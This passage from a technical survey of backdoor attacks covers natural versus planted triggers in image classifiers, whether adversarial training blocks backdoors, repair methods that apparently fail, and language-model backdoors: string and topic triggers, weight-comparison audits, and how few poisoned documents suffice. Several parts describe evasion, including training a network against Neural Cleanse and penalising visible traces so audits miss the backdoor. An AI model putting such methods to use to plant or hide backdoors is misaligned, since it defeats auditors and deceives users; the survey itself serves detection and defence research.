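| Colour filter | 68.0% | 29.5% | 94.4% |
| WaNet warping | 31.5% | 18.9% | 46.4% |

The patches are the most useful result here because a patch is the same on every image, as in BadNets. The input-dependent triggers are hard to tell apart from ordinary adversarial examples, since a network computes a separate change for each image. A trigger that replaces half the picture with part of another one would confuse many people as well.

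The clearest failure is WaNet, whose warps sent an average of 31.5% of CIFAR-10 test images to the target class in clean networks. A tenth of the test set already belongs to that class, so the warps moved only about a quarter of the other images. When Nguyen and Tran planted their warp, it worked on more than 99%. Tao and colleagues suggest that clean networks do not respond because such distortions of lines don't occur in real photographs.

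They also tried a type of trigger that was not on their list, a fixed change to the frequencies that make up an image. It succeeded 89.4% of the time on average across 20 networks, so a list of known attacks probably misses some of the patterns that clean models respond to.

None of these searches tested for edge-case triggers, because each one looked for a change that works on any input. A clean model would have the counterpart of an edge-case backdoor if it consistently put a rare kind of natural image in the same wrong class, which most people would call an ordinary mistake.

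### Adversarially trained networks

If natural triggers are a form of adversarial weakness, adversarial training should remove some of them. Tao and colleagues ran two of their searches on five adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. Each network was trained with a different perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, which here limits the Euclidean length of the change to the input.

The patch search still found triggers within the size limit at the smaller budgets, with success rates above 70%. For the network trained at $\varepsilon = 5$, the patch had to be much larger than the limit, but that network classified only 56.1% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.8% for a normally trained one.

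The second search changed the features of the whole image, and its results did not follow the strength of the training. The trigger it found worked on 20% of images at $\varepsilon = 1$ but on 60% at $\varepsilon = 3$. Each setting was searched only once, so the search may have missed a better trigger at $\varepsilon = 1$, and it's hard to say which network was more vulnerable.

The patches also far exceed the budgets. A 22-by-22-pixel patch has 1,452 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1 and the patch changes each by 0.5, the change has a length of about 19, nearly four times the largest budget. The fact that patches still work is therefore weak evidence against a shared cause. The larger patch needed at $\varepsilon = 5$ is modest evidence for a shared cause, because the network had learned to resist small changes, not patches.

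### One pixel against several hundred

The strongest argument for separate causes is the size of the triggers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted triggers in a ResNet-18 for ImageNet by tampering with the code that computes the loss during fine-tuning. The triggers had no effect on the network before the attack. The table compares them with a natural patch and a larger planted patch that Tao and colleagues show side by side. All shares are for 224-by-224-pixel images.

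| Trigger | Pixels changed | Share of image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted single pixel, ResNet-18 | 1 | 0.002% | 99% |
| Planted small pattern, ResNet-18 | 9 | 0.02% | 99% |
| Natural patch, VGG16 | About 480 | 0.9% | 93.8% |
| Planted patch, another ImageNet model | About 2,300 | 4.6% | – |

The single pixel lowered clean accuracy from 69.1% to 68.9%, and the nine-pixel pattern did not lower it. A natural trigger can therefore be a fifth of the size of one planted trigger and hundreds of times the size of another. The 2022 paper concluded that clean models are in many cases even more vulnerable than poisoned ones, because natural triggers are smaller. That comparison depends on which attack one picks, since an attack's designer chooses the size of the planted trigger and may make it far larger than the attack needs. The published version of the study, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors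 in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), still shows the VGG16 patch but no longer includes smaller triggers in this finding.

The size of the natural patch is also only an upper limit, since a better search might find a smaller one. The networks in the table differ too, and an attacker who controls the loss has more influence than one who only adds poisoned images. A proper comparison would search for the smallest natural trigger in a network and the smallest trigger that an attacker can plant in the same network with a fixed amount of poison. Even so, the gap between one pixel and about 480 is too wide for these differences alone to explain. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also found a difference within one architecture, ResNet-18. Neural Cleanse returned a small pattern for the network with the planted nine-pixel trigger and a large one for the clean network.

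### A difference of degree or of kind

The two-coordinate example shows why we cannot tell from a trigger's size alone whether poisoning created a new weakness. Suppose clean training left a weight of 2 on $x_2$. A trigger would have to add just over 0.5 to $x_2$ to change the label of a typical input. Poisoning that raises the weight to 20 reduces this to just over 0.05. The trigger is ten times smaller, but it uses a sensitivity that the classifier already had. If the clean weight were zero, no change to $x_2$, however large, would change the label before poisoning, so poisoning would create all of the sensitivity.

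Real networks may contain both cases. One could test this by enlarging or brightening the attacker's pattern and checking whether the target class's score rises steadily in a clean network. Huang and colleagues found that the BadNets patch succeeded 0.52% of the time without poison, but we can't tell from this result whether the network responded weakly or not at all.

Feature reliability gives another way to compare the two. With no poisoned examples, the formula for reliability becomes $c_t/(c_t + c_o)$, the share of clean examples with the feature that belong to the target class. A natural trigger can be a feature for which this share happens to be high. In one clean text classifier, Tao and colleagues found that inserting the word "tomatoes" changed the predicted sentiment of 90% of film reviews. In *PELICAN*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) attribute natural triggers in models that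 analyse compiled programs to defects in the data or the training process. In these models, a single inserted instruction can be the trigger.

If these triggers come from the training data, a trigger found in one network should also work on others trained on the same images. Tao and colleagues built triggers to work on three CIFAR-10 networks at once and tried them on five more with different architectures. Most succeeded on over 70% of images, although one type dropped to about half on three of the networks. Retraining a ResNet-18 with other settings, such as a smaller batch size, left success rates at about 50% or more. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account that networks share non-robust features because they learn them from the same data. But because all the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, the test can't distinguish quirks of that dataset from features that identify its ten classes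 everywhere. Telling them apart would require a second collection of pictures of the same classes.

Defences also work differently against natural and planted triggers. STRIP, a method for catching triggered inputs, blends each input with many clean images and flags it if the predicted label hardly changes. Against natural triggers that alter a limited number of pixels and work on every class, STRIP missed at least 20% of triggered images in 17 of 20 ImageNet networks. Tao and colleagues explain that these triggers consist of features that networks normally use, so the features of the clean images compete with them.

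By contrast, Grosse and colleagues' stability test detected patterns from clean networks, perhaps because random noise contains no features of other classes. A natural trigger may therefore still work when noise is added to the image but fail when a second photograph is added.

Fine-pruning, another defence, removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images. It hardly reduced the success of natural patches, which could mean that they rely on neurons that clean images often activate. But Tao and colleagues searched for new patches after pruning, so the result doesn't show whether the old ones still worked. A fair comparison would require running the same search on a poisoned network after pruning.

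*Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) contains the most recent comparison of natural and planted triggers, in models that read program code. Across 44 combinations of model, task and target output, natural triggers were common, including in large models. They were less effective than planted ones, but inputs containing them were harder to separate from clean inputs in the models' internal representations. The researchers attribute natural triggers partly to bias in the training data and report that the training procedure has little influence. They warn that an ordinary user may set off a natural trigger by accident, for instance with a variable name. Such a trigger is close to an edge case, because it already occurs in some unaltered inputs.

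Natural and planted triggers differ only by degree in size and reliability, since both vary widely and their ranges overlap. The attacker's freedom to choose the pattern is harder to describe as a difference of degree. An attacker on a clean model can choose a target class but has to accept whatever pattern the search finds, and for some forms, such as WaNet's warp, it finds nothing useful. A poisoner can choose the pattern in advance, such as a yellow sticker or a single pixel, though Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that a white pixel makes a poor trigger for photographs of the Arctic.

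Natural triggers therefore show that a model can respond to a small fixed pattern without being poisoned. This doesn't mean that a planted trigger uses the same response, and for arbitrary patches the evidence suggests that poisoning creates most of the response.

### False alarms in backdoor detection

Detectors that reconstruct triggers depend on the difference in size. Neural Cleanse, for example, treats an unusually small pattern as a sign of poisoning. On the 2022 study's clean models, it and two other detectors found 24, 53 and 65 patch triggers with high success rates. Tao and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *Ex-Ray*, which found that natural backdoors cause many such false positives. A reconstructed trigger shows that someone could exploit the model, which may be reason enough to repair or reject it, but it is weak evidence of how the weakness got there.

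Pattern size can also make a backdoored network look clean. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added a term to the training loss that repeatedly ran the Neural Cleanse search and taught the network to classify images correctly despite the pattern the search found. Afterwards, Neural Cleanse returned a larger pattern for the backdoored network than for a clean one. The planted nine-pixel trigger still worked 99.94% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by 0.9 percentage points.

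Researchers are still working on the problem of detectors flagging clean models as backdoored. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, hypothesizes that a detector's false positive rate rises with the number of natural vulnerabilities in clean models. For language models, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) recommends that trigger searches exclude words naturally associated with the suspected output.

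False alarms can have other causes too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a language model's weights. It wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed both errors, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run.

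Clean models trained on the same data would show how small natural triggers usually are for a task, and so how small a pattern must be to suggest poisoning. But *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* points out that a defender who already has a clean model for the task could simply use it.

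## Does adversarial training protect against backdoors?

If adding a trigger is just a small change to the input, adversarial training should make a network ignore it. Two early tests gave opposite results. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), Weng, Lee and Wu found that adversarially trained networks were much easier to backdoor. Manoj and Blum found that adversarial training stopped a backdoor attack almost completely.

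### Robust networks that learned the trigger more easily

Weng and colleagues trained two networks of the same architecture on poisoned data, one with standard training and one with PGD adversarial training. The trigger was a small sticker in the bottom right corner, 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 pixels on ImageNet. They put the sticker only on images of the target class (clean-label poisoning) and did not distort these images first, which makes the attack weak.

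In the experiments, 5% of the training examples were poisoned. On CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 images, or half of the target class. PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and by up to 8 of 255 levels on the other datasets.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
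| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The same thing happened with less poison and smaller triggers. With 1% poison on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the backdoor's success rate from 15.2% to 88.9%. With a single-pixel trigger, the rate rose from 31.1% to 69.8%. Interval bound propagation, a training method that gives networks a proven guarantee against small input changes, raised the rate on MNIST from 36.3% to 92.4%. In their supplement, Weng and colleagues doubled the number of filters in each layer and measured the budget as a Euclidean length, and the backdoor still became stronger.

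They attribute the result to the features each network uses. They computed saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a prediction, and found that the adversarially trained network relied more on features that people can recognise. A sticker that always appears with the target class is a robust feature in this sense, so an adversarially trained network readily learns it.

The paper's reviewers at NeurIPS, where it was published, found the phenomenon interesting but questioned whether it showed a trade-off between two kinds of robustness. In their published meta-review, they proposed the narrower reading that robust models use different features from ordinary ones and are therefore more likely to learn triggers that agree with the correct label.

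The loss function supports the narrower reading. An ordinary network learns little from a clean-label sticker on a truck because it already gives "truck" a high probability. During adversarial training, PGD first weakens the evidence for "truck" that small changes can affect. If that lowers the probability of "truck" from 0.99 to 0.5, the training signal from the image becomes fifty times as large. A change of 8 levels cannot hide the sticker, so it is among the best remaining evidence for the label.

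When poisoned images have wrong labels, ordinary training already pushes the model to rely on the patch almost as strongly as it can, and the patch usually works on nearly every image. This leaves adversarial training little room to strengthen the attack, so Weng and colleagues' result applies mainly to clean-label patches.

Another of their triggers removed the blue channel from a small region of the image. They describe it as non-robust from a human perspective, but adversarial training still raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. An adversary who can change each colour value by only 8 levels usually cannot restore the missing blue, so the feature is robust to the changes used in training, whether or not a person would notice it.

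They also report that two methods for finding poisoned training images failed on the adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, poisoned images made up 50.1% of those that one method removed at the 5% poisoning rate, 10.6% at the 1% rate and 5.2% at the 0.5% rate. They made up 50%, 10% and 5% of the target class, so the method did barely better than removing images of that class at random. However, the comparison network had ordinary training and dirty-label poison, so the test cannot separate the effect of adversarial training from that of correct labels.

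### Robust networks that ignored the trigger

Manoj and Blum tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, using dirty-label poisoning. Their trigger was an "X" in the top left corner that changed no pixel by more than 0.3, which was also the PGD budget. The table shows their results with "0" as the target class. An error under attack means that PGD found a change within the budget that made the network's prediction differ from the example's label.

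| Poisoned share of training set | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training | Training error, adversarial training | Training error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 17% | 24% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 22% | 27% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 33% | 41% |

After adversarial training, the attack's success rate was never above 6% for any of the ten target classes. With adversarial training, the training error rose almost exactly in step with the share of poisoned data. The network seems to have kept giving the poisoned digits their true labels, which count as errors because the attacker changed the labels. Someone training the network would see this high error and could suspect the data. Ordinary training gives no such warning, since its training error stayed at 1%.

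Manoj and Blum also prove when this approach works. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of triggers that the attacker may use. The robust loss of a classifier $h$ on a set of examples $S$ is the share of examples that some permitted trigger makes it get wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}(h,S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ \max_{T\in\mathcal{F}}\ \mathbf{1}\big[h(T(x))\ne y\big].$$

The learner minimises this loss on the possibly poisoned training set. If the minimum is low and there are enough examples, the resulting classifier resists every trigger in $\mathcal{F}$ on new data too. If the minimum is high, the learner rejects the training set as corrupted, which also defeats the attack.

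The proof assumes that the learner knows $\mathcal{F}$ and that no trigger in it changes an input's true label. It also assumes that the learner can find the minimum, which may take an impractical amount of computing. The collection of robust losses must have a finite VC dimension, so that a low loss on enough training examples implies a low loss on new ones. For neural networks, PGD only approximates the maximum in the formula. Manoj and Blum chose MNIST partly to see whether the method works when these assumptions may not hold.

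Two further theorems relate robust learning to filtering, which means deleting poisoned examples before training. Suppose at most a third of the training set is poisoned and a filter keeps nearly all the clean examples. If some classifier has low robust loss on the filtered set, training on that set gives a classifier that resists the triggers, even if some poisoned examples remain.

The other theorem shows that a robust learning method can be turned into a filter if it can learn a trigger-resistant classifier even when a share $2\alpha$ of the training set is corrupted, with $\alpha$ at most one sixth. Intuitively, such a classifier disagrees with the false labels, so the examples it gets wrong are suspicious. Robust learning and filtering therefore need about the same number of examples. They are also about equally hard computationally if the learner can minimise the robust loss efficiently,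 as is possible for some linear classifiers.

Weng and colleagues' results are consistent with these theorems. Both studies used a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, but a sticker can change pixels by much more than 0.3, and PGD does not train against changes that large. Manoj and Blum's proofs also concern mislabelled poison, whereas Weng and colleagues' poisoned images had correct labels.

### The budget and the trigger

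The two-coordinate example shows why the size of the trigger matters. An input's class is the sign of $x_1$, which is $-1$ or $+1$, and the trigger adds 0.1 to $x_2$. Suppose an adversary may change each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ during training. Ignoring noise, a classifier with score $x_1 + wx_2$ gets clean examples right despite these changes only if $w < (1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$. It fits the attacker's false labels despite these changes only if $w > (1+\varepsilon)/(0.1-\varepsilon)$.

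| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Weight needed to fit the poison | Largest weight that clean examples allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.02 | 12.8 | 49 |
| 0.04 | 17.3 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 19 |
| 0.08 | 54 | 11.5 |

When the perturbation budget is small, a classifier can meet both conditions, but it needs a larger weight on the trigger than ordinary training would require. Adversarial training can therefore strengthen the backdoor. Once the budget reaches about half the trigger's size, no weight meets both conditions, because the adversary can move a clean input and its triggered version to the same point, and a classifier can't give one point two labels. Clean examples outnumber poisoned ones, so the classifier learns the clean labels instead of the backdoor.

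In clean-label poisoning, the labels are correct, so they don't contradict the images. However, if the trigger fits within the perturbation budget, PGD can add it to images of other classes during adversarial training, and those images keep their own labels. This gives the model counterexamples that the poisoned data lack, namely images with the trigger but without the target label.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, using several budgets, triggers and kinds of adversarial change. For a clean-label checkerboard patch, the attack's success rate rose with the per-pixel budget and was still 100% at 12/255, where clean accuracy had fallen to about 80%. At 16/255, the attack's success rate was close to zero and clean accuracy was about 70%. They write that the success rate starts to fall above 16/255,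 but 16/255 was the largest budget they tested.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the earlier finding was incomplete because Weng and colleagues ignored the budget. But the supplement to the earlier paper includes results for a budget of 16/255, where the patch still worked on 100% of CIFAR-10 images and 70.2% of ImageNet images. The disagreement on CIFAR-10 may be due to the amount of poison, since Gao and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the training set and Weng and colleagues poisoned 5%. The two groups also used different networks. The conflict in the two-coordinate example can't explain the drop at 16/255, because a black-and-white patch changes many pixels by over 100 levels. It is therefore still uncertain whether a large budget reliably stops patches.

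The results for faint triggers fit the example better. Gao and colleagues blended a cartoon into every poisoned image at a strength of 0.1. Adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 cut the attack's success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.50% to 87.17%. If the cartoon and the photograph differ by about a third of the brightness range on average, this trigger changes a typical pixel by 8 or 9 levels, roughly twice the budget. The journal version also tested stronger blends, and a budget of 8/255 nearly eliminated the backdoor up to a strength of 0.15 and greatly weakened it at 0.2.

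For patch triggers, the kind of perturbation used in training mattered more than its size. Spatial adversarial training moves pixels to slightly different positions instead of changing their brightness. It reduced the attack success rate of a 3-by-3 checkerboard trigger from 100% to 3.03%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 94.82% to 84.21%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the movement distorts the patch. For example, shifting a checkerboard by one pixel swaps its black and white squares. A cartoon spread over the whole image would still be recognisable after such a shift, and spatial training did not stop that trigger.

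Random changes to the training images were much less effective than adversarial ones. When random spatial shifts lowered clean accuracy as much as spatial adversarial training did, the patch still worked on 44.98% of images. When random noise lowered accuracy by a similar amount, the blended trigger still worked on 56.86%. The protection therefore depends on changes that exploit what the network has learned, not just on variety in the training images.

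Because a defender does not know the trigger, Gao and colleagues combined spatial and per-pixel changes in adversarial training. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this cut the average attack success rate from 97.24% to 2.44%, but it also cut average accuracy on clean images from 94.41% to 81.60%. They then designed poison for an adversarially trained network, and it succeeded less than 3% of the time. This is weak evidence that no attacker could do better, because the same poison succeeded at most 48.68% of the time even against ordinary training.

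The experiments suggest that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to the changes it trains on and more dependent on whatever those changes leave intact. A faint blended image stops working as a trigger, while a patch may work better. Whether adversarial training protects against a backdoor therefore depends on the trigger and on the changes used in training.

None of these experiments tested edge-case triggers. A photograph of a Southwest plane labelled "truck" conflicts with a correctly labelled plane only if PGD can turn both into the same image, and two different photographs are usually much too far apart for that. Adversarial training with small brightness changes or small shifts therefore should not prevent the network from learning the false label.

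### Later evidence

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) analyses dirty-label poison in kernel models. It represents adversarial training as a wider kernel, which gives distant examples more weight, and derives that this weakens the poison. In the two-coordinate example, a kernel with a width of 0.02 gave almost no weight to a clean example 0.1 away from a triggered input. With a width of 0.1, the clean example gets 61% of the weight of a poisoned example exactly at the input. If 1% of the examples carry the trigger, the clean ones then easily outweigh them. However, the wider kernel also makes the model less able to learn real distinctions over short distances.

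The analysis also shows that many copies of a poisoned example can produce an effective backdoor with little curvature in the model's score. This agrees with Grosse and colleagues, who found that predictions around triggered inputs are unusually stable.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports a different result for an attack it introduces, called Grond. Adversarial training did not reduce Grond's success on three CIFAR-10 networks with different architectures, even though Grond's trigger is itself a special kind of adversarial perturbation. The training did make the networks much more resistant to PGD.

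If the trigger fits within the training budget, this is a serious exception to the explanation based on size. But adversarial training with PGD leaves many weaknesses inside the budget. Weng and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network still misclassified more than half of the test images under attack. An attacker who optimises the trigger may find one of these weaknesses, and poisoning would then strengthen it.

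### Repairing a poisoned network

Adversarial examples can also help repair a network after poisoning. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing*, Mu and colleagues generate untargeted adversarial examples against the poisoned network, then fine-tune it to label them correctly. They reason that these examples activate many of the same neurons as the trigger, so this training should also correct the network's response to the trigger. Their method can work without a separate set of clean images.

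Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, start from a simple bound. Let $S$ be the set of changes that an adversary may make, and assume that adding the trigger to any clean image is one of them. The backdoor risk $R_{\text{bd}}$ is the share of images from other classes that the trigger sends to the target class. The adversarial risk $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of the same images that some change in $S$ causes the network to misclassify. A successful trigger is one such change, so

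$$R_{\text{bd}} \le R_{\text{adv}}.$$

The bound follows from the definitions and holds no matter what caused the backdoor, so it isn't evidence that backdoors and adversarial examples have a common cause. It can also be very loose. Manoj and Blum's ordinary network trained on clean MNIST had an adversarial risk of 100%, but their trigger never worked on it.

To get a tighter bound, Wei and colleagues compare the poisoned network $h_{\text{bd}}$ with the network $h$ that they are repairing. An altered image $\tilde x$ with correct label $y$ is a shared adversarial example if

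$$h(\tilde x) = h_{\text{bd}}(\tilde x) \ne y,$$

which means that it misleads both networks into giving the same wrong label. If the trigger works on an image in both networks, the triggered image meets this definition. For images on which the trigger worked before the repair, the defender can therefore ignore adversarial examples that mislead only one network or lead the two to different wrong labels. Counting only the shared ones for these images gives a risk $R_{\text{sub}}$ with

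$$R_{\text{bd}} \le R_{\text{sub}} \le R_{\text{adv}}.$$

The repair alternates between two steps on a small set of clean images. PGD first searches for changes to the images that make the poisoned network and the network being repaired predict the same wrong label. Fine-tuning then lowers the probability that the repaired network assigns to that label, while an ordinary loss on clean images maintains accuracy. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class.

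Wei and colleagues had clean images equal in number to 5% of the training data and let PGD change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how often two triggers worked after different repairs, with 10% of the original training data poisoned. NAD and fine-pruning do not use adversarial examples. I-BAU searches for a universal perturbation and trains the network to ignore it.

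| Repair | Patch, CIFAR-10 | Blended, CIFAR-10 | Patch, Tiny ImageNet | Blended, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.03% | 99.92% | 100% | 99.71% |
| Fine-pruning | 57.13% | 99.26% | 99.99% | 95.94% |
| NAD | 2.14% | 97.69% | 0.27% | 94.99% |
| I-BAU | 1.21% | 13.99% | 98.31% | 92.96% |
| Shared adversarial unlearning | 1.53% | 6.14% | 0.53% | 0.06% |

The patch results are weak evidence about adversarial examples, because NAD removed the patch backdoor about as well without them. The blended trigger is more informative because, of the seven repairs tested on CIFAR-10, only I-BAU and shared adversarial unlearning brought its success rate below 50%. The adversarial changes must therefore have affected part of what made this backdoor work.

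A low attack success rate does not always mean that the network has recovered. After shared adversarial unlearning on Tiny ImageNet, the blended trigger sent almost no images to the target class, but it still lowered accuracy. The network labelled 25.27% of triggered images correctly, compared with 50.30% of clean images.

The method failed against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, though it worked on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues point out that the largest pixel change made by the warp averaged 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.172 on CIFAR-10, so only the CIFAR-10 average was within the limit of 0.2. The size of the change can't be the whole explanation, because a white patch also changes dark pixels by more than 0.2, and the method removed that backdoor. PGD may have found smaller changes with the same internal effect as the patch, or the patch backdoor may simply have been easier to erase.

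Defenders can use a poisoned network's adversarial examples to remove its backdoor, but this doesn't show that the network's ordinary adversarial examples have the same origin as the backdoor. Shared adversarial unlearning even depends on a difference between them, since it can remove a backdoor while leaving adversarial examples that the poisoned and repaired networks don't share. Conversely, in Weng and colleagues' MNIST experiment, adversarial training removed most of the network's weakness to small input changes but made the backdoor stronger.

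A stronger test would apply the same repair to a poisoned network and a network trained only on clean data, then measure the smallest adversarial change needed to reach each class. If the repair mainly removes something that poisoning added, the poisoned network's target class should become much harder to reach, while the clean network should hardly change.

### Backdoors that return after repair

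A repaired network may also relearn its backdoor. Min and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, fine-tuned repaired networks on very few poisoned examples. Attack success rose for the existing repair methods they tested, so a low success rate just after repair had not shown that the networks were safe. They also developed an attack that reactivates the backdoor by querying the repaired network, without changing its weights.

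Path-Aware Minimization is based on the view that repaired networks relapse because they stay too close to the poisoned ones. It makes extra updates at points on the path between the two sets of weights, to move the repaired network further away.

This finding supports part of Abad and colleagues' claim that defences can block a trigger without removing the backdoor. Retraining the repaired network on a few poisoned examples tests for a remaining backdoor more directly than their adversarial attacks do, provided that a network that was never poisoned is trained on the same examples for comparison. If the repaired network learns the trigger faster, some of the original backdoor must still be in its weights.

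## Pattern and edge-case triggers in language models

A language model continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A backdoor changes what the model writes when the prompt contains the trigger, for instance by making it switch from English to German.

In language models, a string that never appears in ordinary text can serve the same role as a patch, because an attacker can insert it into any prompt. A topic or situation is more like an edge case, because it can trigger the backdoor without any change to the prompt. For example, a user's unmodified question about Mozart can activate a backdoor for classical music. Unlike an edge case, however, a topic can be common in ordinary text, as classical music is.

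### One behaviour with two triggers

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted the same behaviour with both kinds of trigger. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-4B to add a remark about whales after the first sentence of an otherwise normal answer. In one version the trigger was the string «DEPLOY-7», placed before or after the question. In the other it was any question about classical music. About a fifth of the training examples in each version contained the trigger. The training data for the music version also included 252 questions about other kinds of music, with normal answers, to teach the model to add the remark only for classical music.

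The model learned both triggers. When the trigger was the string, the model mentioned whales in 94% of triggered answers and no clean ones. When the trigger was the topic, the model mentioned them in 79% of answers to new questions about classical music and 2% of clean ones. The string may have worked better because it is the same every time, whereas the model has to recognise the topic from many different words. But the researchers trained each version only once, so part of the gap may be chance.

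Another version made the model criticise Elon Musk whenever a prompt was about him. The training prompts used his name and descriptions such as "the Tesla CEO". When the researchers tested an unseen description, "the SpaceX founder", 97% of the answers were still negative, so the model had linked the behaviour to the person and not only to the words used in training. The reliability view requires this of an edge-case trigger, because the examples must share something the model can detect.

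The music result is harder to explain by rarity alone. The base model's training data must have included a great deal about classical music, almost none of it mentioning whales. In the fine-tuning data, however, every answer to a question about classical music mentioned whales, so the trigger was perfectly reliable. Evidently, a topic that is common in ordinary text can still work as a trigger if the last stage of training contains no counterexamples. Rarity matters more for concealment here. The 2% figure covers only prompts without the trigger, and anyone who asked the model about Bach would probably notice the remarks about whales.

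### Finding the backdoor

Petrowitsch and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could discover the whales without knowing the trigger. The auditor has the suspect model and the base model, and each method compares the two to rank 72,558 words. Its score is the highest rank among five whale-related words.

The first method compares the models' outputs on ordinary text and lists the words that fine-tuning made more likely. The second compares their internal activations on ordinary text. The third compares their weights, finds the main directions in which they changed, and translates those directions into words by estimating how the later layers would transform them. The researchers also trained versions of both backdoors with a penalty for giving whale words any noticeable probability in clean answers.

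| What the method compares | String | Topic | String, with penalty | Topic, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1 | 1 | 8,582 | 274 |
| Activations, simple translation | 131 | 61 | 13,983 | 2,012 |
| Activations, improved translation | 2 | 40 | 368 | 2,694 |
| Weights, improved translation | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Neither trigger was consistently easier to detect. The penalty affected detection much more than the choice of trigger did, because it removed the traces that the first two methods rely on. The topic backdoor remained more visible in the outputs, possibly because ordinary text sometimes mentions classical music. But the activations with the improved translation gave the opposite result, and the researchers advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

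The weight comparison also has a weakness, because its results depend on the order of the model's hidden units. Rearranging them without changing what the model computes dropped the best whale word for the string backdoor from first place to 101st.

The two triggers differed more in how easily a search could find them. Petrowitsch and colleagues examined the weights through which each layer reads its input, and ranked words by how strongly they match what training made those weights respond to. The highest-ranked word for classical music came second, while the highest-ranked piece of «DEPLOY-7» came 112th, behind "whale", "dolphin" and "orca". The researchers attribute this to the whales in every triggered answer, which they say dominate the change in these weights. That cannot be the full explanation, because the music version has the same whale answers and none of its ten highest-ranked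 words is about whales. The scoring also favoured the music topic, since any of several music words counted.

A control model, trained on the same prompts (triggers included) but always with normal answers, casts doubt on the search results. The search ranked the music words third and the string 150th in the control, almost the same as in the backdoored models. It therefore finds what fine-tuning taught the model to detect, whether or not that controls any behaviour. For the two whale backdoors, by contrast, no method ranked a whale word near the top in the controls.

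### How many poisoned documents a rare string needs

A fifth of the training examples in these experiments were poisoned, so the results do not show how little poison is enough. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured this for triggers that are rare strings. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned document contained a short piece of normal text, then the trigger, then gibberish. A successful backdoor makes the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

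The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. For every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues got a similar result when they varied the amount of clean data for a fixed model size. This makes it less likely that two effects cancelled out in the earlier result, with larger models learning from fewer examples while the extra clean text diluted the poison. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that carried a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

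The rarity view explains this part well. If clean text never contains the string, more clean text adds no counterexamples, and the trigger predicts the gibberish perfectly whether the training set has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. A common topic should behave differently. Suppose documents average 1,000 tokens and one in 10,000 is about classical music. The smallest model is trained on 1,200 clean documents about the topic and the largest on 26,000. If the attacker adds 250 poisoned ones, they make up 17% of the documents on the topic for the smallest model and 1% for the largest. To reach half, the attacker would need 1,200 poisoned documents for the smallest model and 26,000 for the largest. The near-constant number should therefore hold only for triggers that don't appear in clean data, but experiments with rare strings cannot test this prediction.

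A rare trigger still has to appear often enough for the model to learn its connection to the output. The string is equally rare and equally reliable with 100 poisoned documents as with 250, but only 250 are enough. Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of successive training steps with poison matters, because packing many poisoned examples into the same step made each one less effective. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) mention in *LLM Forensics* that the makers of the Apertus models put 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, into the training data, and that the trigger did not work reliably in early tests. This is consistent with the failure at 100 documents, but the match may be a coincidence, since those conversations taught the model to switch to German rather than produce gibberish.

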